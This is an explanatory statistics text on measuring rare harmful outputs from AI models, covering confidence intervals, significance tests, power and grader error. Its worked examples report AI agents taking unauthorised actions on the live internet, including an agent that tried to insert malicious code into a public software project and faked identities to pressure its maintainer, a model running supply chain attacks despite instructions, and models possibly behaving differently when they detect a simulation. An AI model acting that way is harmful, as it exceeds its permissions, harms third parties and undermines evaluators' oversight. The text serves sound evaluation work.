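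Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an example of a report that mixes units. As Kaur describes it, the evaluation used 328 held-out prompts and sampled five responses to each. Graders judged the model's response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

That is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one bad answer out of five was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Dividing the 4 prompts by the 1,640 responses would give the lowest of these rates and suggest far more independent evidence than exists. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the answers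 to that prompt were far from independent of one another.

Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents reported how strongly the outcomes were correlated. Developers could easily publish these counts and the correlation, because they already have the data.

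### Whether a failure can happen and how often it does

The calculations so far concern a rate. A single failure can also settle whether the system is capable of the behaviour at all. Kaur treats "capable" and "incapable" as a separate pair of hypotheses. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a harmful output with probability ε, a failure that testers reproduce multiplies the odds on "capable" by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%. When the behaviour is rare, a clean result leaves these odds almost unchanged, because a capable model would usually have passed too.

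That factor of 100 and the 0.77 for a clean run relate to different questions, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that failures are vastly more informative than passes, as Kaur explicitly warns. In the running case, three responses that human reviewers have read and confirmed leave little doubt that the assistant can produce such output, but the rate is still uncertain by a factor of 14.

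The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced both questions in one evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

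The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs had at least one action. Dividing 19 by 122 gives the average number of actions per run, 0.16, rather than a share of runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 10 of 122 is about 4% to 15%, but it pools seven models that behaved very differently. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

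| Model | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to 6.6% (one-sided) |

The last row is weak evidence that any single one of those five models has a low failure rate. If the 44 runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

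Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left. AISI reports that the 19 actions "clustered" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The number of independent outbreaks may be far below ten, and computing a design effect would require knowing which runs influenced which.

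The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere and claims only that it was "possible, sustained, and new", which the evidence supports well. Treating the 21% as a forecast of how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers in ordinary use would be an overreaction, but the incident does prove that the behaviour can occur, even though 112 runs went as planned.

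### Scaling a sample up to a total

A sample can also support an estimate of the total number of harmful outputs, such as the 620 to 8,800 a day in the running case. The best-known example from 2026 involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Around the turn of the year, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

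The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH scaled these shares up to all the images from the period, about 4.6 million (its estimates imply 4.62 million), and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, including 23,338 that showed children.

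| | In the sample | Share | 95% interval for the share | Interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65.0% | 64.3% to 65.6% | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 0.51% | 0.41% to 0.61% | 19,000 to 28,300 |

The same 20,000 images give the first total to within about 1% but the second only to within about 20%. It is reasonable to report the second as "about 23,000", but the sample isn't precise enough to justify all five digits of 23,338. With 101 cases, the normal approximation gives a range of 18,800 to 27,900. It works almost as well as the exact method, even though only one image in 200 belongs to the category. This is another sign that the number of failures matters more than how rare they are.

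The intervals assume that the 4.62 million is exact and that the labels are right. The table in The Decoder describes the analysis as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson said in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that the sample was manually reviewed. Both accounts can be true if people checked the images a model had picked out. A small error rate would greatly affect the estimate for images of children. Mislabelling 20 of the other 19,899 images would change it by about 4,600.

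The definition of a sexualised image affects the estimate more than sampling error does. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate estimate by the New York Times that at least 41% of some 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand.

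The CCDH and Times totals differ by 1.2 million images, about 40 times the margin of sampling error on CCDH's estimate, which is roughly 30,000 either way. CCDH counted men, women and children, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear. The Times counted only women, over a period that began two days later, and meant its figure as a conservative minimum.

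## Telling a real change in the rate from chance

Suppose the developer updates the assistant and draws 10,000 responses from the new version. Reviewers confirm 6 as harmful, against 3 for the old version. The observed harm rate has doubled, from 0.03% to 0.06%. But either count could easily have been a few higher or lower by chance, so the update may have made the assistant more dangerous or changed nothing.

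### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that both versions have the same true harm rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With that threshold, an update that doesn't change the true harm rate has at most a 5% chance of producing a significant difference.

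A p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone caused the difference. It therefore can't be read as the probability that chance was the cause, though people often read a p-value of 0.04 as a 4% probability of this. That probability also depends on how often updates really change the rate. Say the developer tests 100 updates, of which 10 double the rate and 90 leave it alone, and collects enough responses to detect 80% of the doublings. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 8 of the 10 real changes will be significant, and so will about 4.5 of the 90 updates that changed nothing. Chance then accounts for 4.5 of the 12.5 significant results, or 36%.

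### An exact test for two small counts

The textbook comparison of two rates uses the same bell-curve approximation that gave a poor interval for 3 in 10,000. An exact test avoids it. The two samples are equally large, so if the versions have the same rate, each of the nine harmful responses was as likely to come from one version as from the other. The chance that three or fewer came from the old version is the chance of three or fewer heads in nine tosses of a fair coin:

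(1 + 9 + 36 + 84) / 512 = 0.254

A two-sided test also counts differences in the other direction, which doubles this probability to 0.51. If the update changed nothing, two samples with nine harmful responses between them would differ by at least this much about half the time.

If the new version had produced 12 harmful responses instead of 6, the same calculation with 15 tosses would give a p-value of 0.035, which is significant. With 11, it would be 0.057, which is not. So when the old version's sample contains only three harmful responses, the observed rate has to quadruple for the difference to be significant.

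Fisher's exact test extends the coin-toss method to samples of different sizes and failures of any frequency. When harms are this rare, the two give almost the same p-values.

Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value exactly, but it still assumes that the trials are independent. For the incident that AISI reported in August 2026, the test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference between Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). Some of those runs influenced later ones, so the evidence that the two models differ is weaker than a p-value of 0.03 would normally indicate.

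### A significant change can be small

Now suppose the developer could grade a full day's traffic for each version, 10 million responses each, and found 3,000 harmful responses from the old version and 3,200 from the new one. With counts this large, a bell curve approximates the distribution of the difference well. If the true rates are equal, the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about √(3,000 + 3,200), or 79. The observed difference of 200 is 2.54 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of 0.011.

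| Harmful responses, old and new | Responses per version | p-value | New rate divided by old | 95% interval for that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 10,000 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.43 to 12 |
| 3 and 12 | 10,000 | 0.035 | 4.0 | 1.1 to 22 |
| 3,000 and 3,200 | 10 million | 0.011 | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.12 |

The smallest p-value in the table belongs to the smallest change. The 7% rise is much better established than the apparent doubling, but it matters much less than a real doubling would. Whether it matters depends on how severe the 200 extra harmful responses a day are. The p-value doesn't show this, so a report should also give the size of the change and its interval.

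Very large samples also make it harder to attribute a significant difference to the update. If the grader wrongly labelled one more response in every 50,000 as harmful on the second day, that alone would add 200 to the count. A small shift in what users asked about would have a similar effect.

### When both versions answer the same prompts

The calculations so far treat the two samples as separate. But evaluators often give both versions the same prompts, so they can compare the answers prompt by prompt. Suppose each version answers the same 2,000 difficult prompts once, and the old version gives 40 harmful answers and the new one 25.

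| | New version harmless | New version harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Old version harmless | 1,957 | 3 |
| Old version harmful | 18 | 22 |

McNemar's test uses only the 21 prompts on which the versions differ, since the other 1,979 don't show which version is safer. If the versions are equally safe, each of the 21 is equally likely to be a failure of either version, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3, in either direction, is 0.0015. For larger numbers, (b − c)/√(b + c) gives the difference in standard deviations, where b is the number of prompts on which only the old version fails and c is the number on which only the new one does.

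An evaluator who treated the same answers as two separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.08 and might conclude that nothing had changed. The paired test is more sensitive because the same prompts tend to elicit harmful outputs from both versions, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If only 2 prompts had elicited harmful outputs from both, the prompts that did so from just one version would have split 38 to 23, giving a p-value of 0.07, and pairing would have helped very little.

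A two-sided p-value doesn't give the direction of a difference. In *Safety Game*, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) used McNemar's test on SafetyBench to compare their method of choosing among candidate answers with several alternatives. They report p-values below 0.0001 for almost all pairs and call the improvements "statistically decisive". Their method had the highest accuracy on four of the five models they tested. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 39.0% and the best alternative scored 44.6%, so a tiny p-value for that pair would be strong evidence that their method was worse.

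### How many responses a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates of the two versions, and n the number of responses from each. The observed difference varies around the true one with a standard error of

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

The test finds a significant rise when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that cutoff, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true difference must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Setting p₂ − p₁ = 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

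n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise from 0.03% to 0.06% takes about 78,500 responses per version, or roughly 8% more with an exact test. With the developer's 10,000 responses per version, an exact test would detect a true doubling only about 9% of the time.

| Change from 0.03% | Responses per version | Expected harmful responses, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Up by a tenth, to 0.033% | 5.5 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
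| Up by half, to 0.045% | 262,000 | 78 and 118 |
| Doubled, to 0.06% | 78,500 | 24 and 47 |
| Halved, to 0.015% | 157,000 | 47 and 24 |

Showing that a fix has halved the rate takes twice as many responses as detecting a doubling, because a safer version produces fewer failures to count.

Public test suites are far smaller than this. Kaur simulated comparisons at the sizes of eight of them, with the harm rate falling from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts), with 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts). So a developer who halved a 1% harm rate and tested both versions on AdvBench would usually fail to detect the improvement. Kaur calculates that 80% power requires 4,670 prompts per version, the same number the formula above gives. When the harm rate starts at 8%, half of the suites are large enough.

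These percentages are for a one-sided test, which tests only for a fall and so needs less evidence. With a two-sided test, the power for 2,100 prompts would be about 47%. Kaur also treats the versions' answers as separate samples, and pairing them by prompt could raise the power considerably. In the most favourable case, where the new version fails only on prompts that the old one also failed, McNemar's test would reach 80% power with about 1,600 shared prompts.

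### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A test with low power will usually find no significant difference, even if the new version is worse. In a February 2026 study of forbidden tool calls, Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models attempt fewer forbidden actions when software blocks those actions. The difference was not significant for any of the six models, and the largest was 4.5 percentage points. But with about 252 results per group, the smallest effect they could detect with 80% power was 10 to 13 points. They rightly conclude that they found no detectable deterrent, and that a smaller one may exist.

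Their limit is probably optimistic, because it ignores the correlation between repeated runs. If that correlation is 0.8, as guessed earlier, the smallest detectable effect is about 19 points. Groups of this size are also far too small to detect changes in rare harms. If the old version never failed and each group had 252 independent results, a test would have 80% power only if the new version failed about 3% of the time, a hundred times the rate in the running example.

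Equal counts don't show that the rate stayed the same if the counts are small. If both versions of the assistant produced 3 harmful responses in 10,000, the p-value would be 1, the highest possible, yet the new version's true rate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 7.5 times the old one.

A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. Before collecting data, the developer chooses a margin, the largest rise in the harm rate that it would accept. The null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least that margin. The developer may claim non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below the margin.

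Suppose a developer will accept a rise of at most 0.01 percentage points, which is 1,000 extra harmful responses a day at 10 million responses a day. If the old version gives 3 harmful responses in 10,000 and the new version gives 6, the difference is not significant, but the confidence interval for the rise extends to about 0.09 points, so the developer can't claim non-inferiority. If the counts are 3,000 and 3,200 in 10 million, the interval runs from 46 to 354 extra harmful responses a day. The new version is then significantly worse, but it still passes the non-inferiority test because the upper limit is below 1,000.

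If both versions truly have a rate p, the sample needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / margin².

At a rate of 0.03%, showing that a new version's rate is not higher by more than a margin of 0.01 percentage points takes about 471,000 responses per version. A margin of 0.03 points takes about 52,000, but it would allow the rate to double. The margin is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and developers should choose it before seeing the results, because afterward they could always pick one that the new version passes. They should also compare every new version with the same reference version. If each release only had to stay within 0.01 points of its predecessor, ten releases could raise the rate from 0.03% to 0.13% without failing a test.

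Developers often make claims that need a margin, which is the largest difference they would accept. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter's commentary on an OpenAI system card, reports OpenAI's finding that two new models "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations". How reassuring this is depends on what margin OpenAI would have chosen and whether its tests could have ruled out a larger difference.

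### Testing twenty kinds of harm at once

Safety reports usually break results down by category, such as self-harm, weapons or fraud. If a developer tests 20 categories at the 5% level and the update has changed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%,

provided the tests are independent. (Testing one rate again every day after release inflates false alarms in a similar way.)

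The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 categories each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's correction keeps the same limit and can detect more real changes. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

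Cartagena and Teixeira applied the Bonferroni correction to 18 comparisons between sets of instructions. Sixteen had p-values below the corrected limit of 0.0028, and the other two had p-values of 0.007 and 0.017. Holm's correction would have set limits of 0.025 and 0.05 for those two, so all 18 would have been significant. But the repeated runs make these p-values too small. When the researchers randomly selected one run of each setup, and did this 100 times, 13 of the 16 comparisons stayed significant every time.

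Controlling the false discovery rate is a looser standard. It allows some false alarms but limits their average share of all alarms to, say, 5%. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, also ranks the p-values. It finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 5%/20, and flags that category and every category ranked before it.

Suppose the five smallest of the 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03. Without correction, the developer would flag all five categories. Holm's correction flags only one, because 0.004 is above its limit of 5%/19, or 0.0026. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure flags four, because 0.009 is below its limit of 0.01 while 0.03 is above its limit of 0.0125.

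Stricter corrections miss more real harms. Suppose the rate truly doubles from 0.03% to 0.06% in 5 of the 20 categories, and the developer has 78,500 responses per version in each category. The approximate averages would be as follows.

| Rule | Real doublings missed, of 5 | False alarms, of 15 unchanged categories |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
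| Holm at 5% | 2.9 | 0.04 |

Holm's correction prevents less than one false alarm on average, but it also causes the test to miss about two more doublings. That is a poor trade if a false alarm leads only to another round of testing. A developer looking for new dangers would do better to flag categories on weaker evidence and then test the flagged ones again on fresh responses. The strict correction suits claims of success, because if a developer tests 20 categories and announces the one that improved, the improvement is likely to be due to chance.

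Splitting the results by category also leaves fewer failures in each. If the 0.03% in the running example were the total for 20 equally common harms, each would have a rate of 0.0015%. Detecting a doubling in just one of them would take about 1.6 million responses per version, before any correction.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a type of unauthorised behaviour in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed it in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The article doesn't give the number of runs. If it was the same for every model, the smallest number that fits these percentages is 48, with Astra completing the behaviour in 14 runs and Sol in 3. The next smallest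 is 96. The table assumes 48 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with the behaviour | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 of 48 | 29.2% | 17% to 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | 1.3% to 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 48 | 0% | up to 6.1% (one-sided) |

Fisher's test comparing Astra with Sol gives a p-value of 0.006. Astra's rate is 23 percentage points higher, with an interval from about 8 to 38, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The slight overlap between the two models' separate intervals doesn't rule out a significant difference, though readers often assume it does. The true rates could be equal only if both lay at unlikely ends of their intervals, and the test takes this into account. The p-value for Sol against GPT-5.5 is 0.24, so those results don't show that Sol is worse than its predecessor.

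These results depend on the assumed 48 runs. With 96 runs per model, the p-value for Astra against Sol would fall below 0.001. Counts of 7 of 24 and 1 of 16 would round to the same two percentages, but the p-value would be about 0.16, so readers need the counts as well as the percentages. A p-value also can't address the limitation AISI considers most important, that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed their behavior as a result.

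OpenAI compared the same two models and got the opposite result. Astra's system card describes a simulation of internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. If Sol faced the same number of tasks and the flags were independent, the p-value for the difference is about 0.0002, and Astra's rate of flags was 30% to 69% lower than Sol's (95% confidence interval).

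Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either result, unless AISI's groups were very small. The results can both be right, because OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, while AISI ran security tests without the classifiers that normally block such behaviour. OpenAI concludes from its evaluations that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". The Codex figures support that claim for coding tasks like OpenAI's own, but AISI's results are evidence against extending it to security work without those classifiers.

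## How grader errors distort the count of rare harms

The calculations so far assumed that the labels "harmful" and "harmless" were correct. In the running case, human reviewers confirmed only 3 of the automated grader's 13 flags, so the flagged rate was more than four times the confirmed rate. This can happen even with a good grader, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by more than 3,000 to 1. A tiny error rate on the harmless responses can therefore produce more false alarms than there are real harms.

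### What a flag means

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the grader in the running case has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Both figures start from outputs whose true label is known. A developer looking at a flagged output knows only that it was flagged, and so needs the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful.

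Bayes' theorem gives the precision. Let p be the true harm rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. A random response is harmful and flagged with probability Se × p, and harmless but flagged with probability (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

precision = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)]

With p = 0.0003, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful is 0.00027 / (0.00027 + 0.0009997), or 21%. In 10,000 responses, the grader flags 2.7 harmful responses and 10 harmless ones on average. The table shows results for the same grader on a full day of 10 million responses at three base rates.

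| True harm rate | Harmful responses | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Precision | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% | 0.999% |
| 0.03% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 9,997 | 21% | 0.127% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.101% |

When the true rate is 1%, the flagged rate is almost exactly right, but only because 10,000 misses nearly cancel 9,900 false alarms. When the true rate is 0.001%, the flagged rate is about 100 times too high. The flagged rate can't fall much below 0.1%, because the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 however safe the assistant becomes. If a fix cut the true rate from 0.03% to 0.001%, the number of flags would fall by only a fifth, and the developer might conclude that the fix had barely worked.

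Someone who hears "99.9%" and assumes that a flag is almost certainly right commits the base-rate fallacy, which is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

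Axelsson writes mainly about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumes a small installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even if the software catches every break-in, at least two thirds of its alarms will be real only if it wrongly flags no more than one in 100,000 harmless records. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 67% to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more.

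The same is true of the running case. Raising the grader's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase its precision from 21% to only 23%, while raising its specificity from 99.9% to 99.99% would increase its precision to 73%. Axelsson also cites research on industrial plant operators suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Because 79% of this grader's flags are false, its reviewers may become careless.

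Although the number of flags is a poor estimate of the harm rate, flags are a very efficient way to find harmful responses. A flagged response is about 700 times as likely to be harmful as a random one.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the developer knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flagged rate f to the true rate. The table's flagged rates come from

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p),

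and solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. For 13 flags in 10,000, it gives

(0.0013 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0003 / 0.899 = 0.033%,

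or about 3,300 harmful responses a day. That is close to the human reviewers' figure, but it relies on knowing the specificity almost exactly. The next table keeps the 13 flags and changes only what the developer believes about the grader.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate | Harmful responses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.80% | −0.078% | impossible |
| 90% | 99.87% | 0% | 0 |
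| 90% | 99.90% | 0.033% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.089% | 8,900 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.133% | 13,300 |
| 80% | 99.90% | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| 100% | 99.90% | 0.030% | 3,000 |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity nearly triples the estimated harm rate, while an error of ten points in the sensitivity hardly changes it. Specificity is hard to measure that precisely. If the grader flags one of 1,000 responses that people have confirmed as harmless, the estimated specificity is 99.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 99.44% to 99.997%. That interval is consistent with corrected harm rates from zero to 0.14%.

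The correction can also give a negative rate when the specificity is exactly right. The Bristol Vaccine Centre, in a guide to its software for estimating how common a disease is, notes that the formula fails when the flagged rate is below 1 − Sp. In the running case, almost one sample in five would fall below that threshold by chance, with fewer than 10 flags in 10,000. Reporting such a result as "0%" would wrongly suggest that the assistant is harmless, when the sample is too small for this method.

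Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. Applied to harm rates, it is

Var = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of responses the grader labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled harmless and harmful responses used to measure its accuracy. When p is 0.0003, the factor p² shrinks the sensitivity term to almost nothing, but (1 − p)² barely reduces the specificity term.

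Grading more responses shrinks only the term containing n. Even if the grader labelled unlimited traffic, the developer would need about half a million human-labelled harmless responses to reduce the standard error to 0.005%. If people instead labelled half a million random responses, the developer could count the harmful ones directly, without a grader, and the standard error would be 0.0025%.

For rare harms, correcting for grader errors can be a worse use of human labels than simply counting the harms those labels identify. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the harm rate must be above about 0.14%. They also tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None met the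 condition, even though the outcomes were not rare.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of label. It takes the grader's flagged rate on a large sample and adds the average difference between human and grader labels (human minus grader) on a small random one. Suppose the grader flags 0.127% of a day's traffic. In a random sample of 10,000 responses, people find 3 harmful and the grader flags 13. The estimate is 0.127% + (3 − 13)/10,000 = 0.027%.

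With this grader, the standard error is about 0.032%, compared with 0.017% for the human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms add noise. Tuned versions of the method give noisy grader labels less weight. The best weight here is about 0.21, which makes the variance only 19% lower than with human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues also show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if harm is more common in the human-labelled sample than in the traffic. This difference doesn't bias the Rogan-Gladen correction, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) compares such methods for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. It tests limits from 1% to 99%, so its experiments don't show which method works best for a limit like 0.03%.

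### Two-stage review

Reading the flagged responses takes much less work. In two-stage review, people check every response that the grader flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. Reading the 13 flagged responses takes a few minutes and removes the false alarms, so the specificity no longer affects the estimate. If the sensitivity is known to be 90%, the three responses confirmed as harmful give a harm rate of 3/0.9 in 10,000, or 0.033%, with a standard error of about 0.018%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the same rate from the unread flags, but with a standard error of 0.040% even if the specificity is known exactly.

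The flags contain no information about what the grader missed. In *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, Walter explains that medicine has the same problem, because doctors usually perform the confirming procedure only on people who test positive. These results give the test's precision but not its sensitivity.

Suppose the reviewers also read 1,000 of the 9,987 unflagged responses and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of unflagged responses could still be harmful. That is about 30 responses, ten times the number confirmed. At that limit, the sample of 10,000 would contain 33 harmful responses, and the grader's sensitivity would be 9%. The harm rate would be 0.33%, almost four times the upper end of the interval calculated earlier from the three confirmed cases, because that calculation left out any harmful responses the grader missed.

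Finding no harmful responses among 1,000 unflagged ones therefore provides little reassurance about rare harms. To show that the grader misses no more harmful responses than it finds, the reviewers would need to check about 10,000 unflagged responses from the day's traffic and find none harmful. To show that it misses at most one for every ten it finds, they would need to check about 100,000 with the same result.

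The developer can estimate sensitivity more easily by running the grader on responses known to be harmful, perhaps from user complaints. If the grader flags 90 of 100, the interval for its sensitivity is 82% to 95%, and three confirmed cases would imply fewer than four harmful responses in the sample. But this assumes the harms people complain about are as hard to detect as the rest. People are more likely to report blatant failures, and a grader is also more likely to catch them, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high.

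### Sampling near the cut-off

Many graders score each response and flag those above a cut-off. If most missed harms score just below the cut-off, reviewers can find more of them by reading a larger share of the responses in that range. They can then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Say 500 of the 9,987 unflagged responses score just below the cut-off and the other 9,487 score far below it. The reviewers have time to read 1,000, so they read all 500 near the cut-off and a random 500 of the rest. Each response near the cut-off counts once, while each one sampled from the rest represents 9,487/500, or about 19 responses. If the reviewers find two harmful responses near the cut-off and none elsewhere, they estimate that the grader missed 2 × 1 + 0 × 19 = 2. Without the weights, they would scale 2 in 1,000 up to an estimate of about 20. A simple random sample of 1,000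 would have missed both harmful responses about 81% of the time.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this kind of targeted audit for the boundary between its grader's labels for safe outputs and failures to refuse. The paper's own check covered 100 random outputs. Even if all 100 labels had been right, the grader's error rate could have been as high as 3%.

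The drawback of this method is that reviewers read fewer responses that score far below the cut-off. If they find no harm in 500 of these, that group could still contain up to about 57 missed harms. With the simple random sample, the limit was about 30 in total. Sampling more heavily near the cut-off improves the estimate if the misses are there, but raises the upper bound if they could be anywhere.

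Graders confidently score some harmful responses as safe. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested several judges on 200 human-labeled responses, including 10 harmful ones that its main judge had confidently scored as safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the 10, and it was the same one. Where the main judge was uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses. Because the 10 were cases that another judge had already missed, the one-in-10 result doesn't estimate either model's general sensitivity. But it suggests that different graders tend to miss the same harmful responses, so adding a second grader may recover far fewer of the missed harms than its overall sensitivity would imply.

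### When reviewers disagree

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most among the unflagged responses. If a reviewer wrongly calls one in 200 harmless responses harmful, reading 1,000 unflagged responses will produce about five apparent misses even if the grader missed nothing. Scaling up to all 9,987 unflagged responses would then add about 50 false cases to the estimate of harmful responses. The same error rate would add only 0.05 of a case among the 13 flagged responses. A second reviewer should therefore independently read any unflagged response that the first reviewer calls harmful.

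But graders can disagree without anyone being mistaken, as the clinicians did over OpenAI's answers to users in distress. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two annotators followed the same published hazard categories and still disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses. The researchers used one designated annotator's label for those 29, and the other's for 7 responses that the first could not judge. This makes the labels consistent, but designating the other annotator would have produced a different harm rate.

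Suppose a second team reads the 13 flags in the running case and confirms five, two of which the first team also confirmed. The harm rate is 0.02% if both teams must agree, 0.03% if the first team decides alone, 0.05% if the second does, and 0.06% if either team's judgment is enough. A true rate exists only relative to a stated rule and a stated way of settling disputes. It is the rate that would result from applying both carefully to every response.

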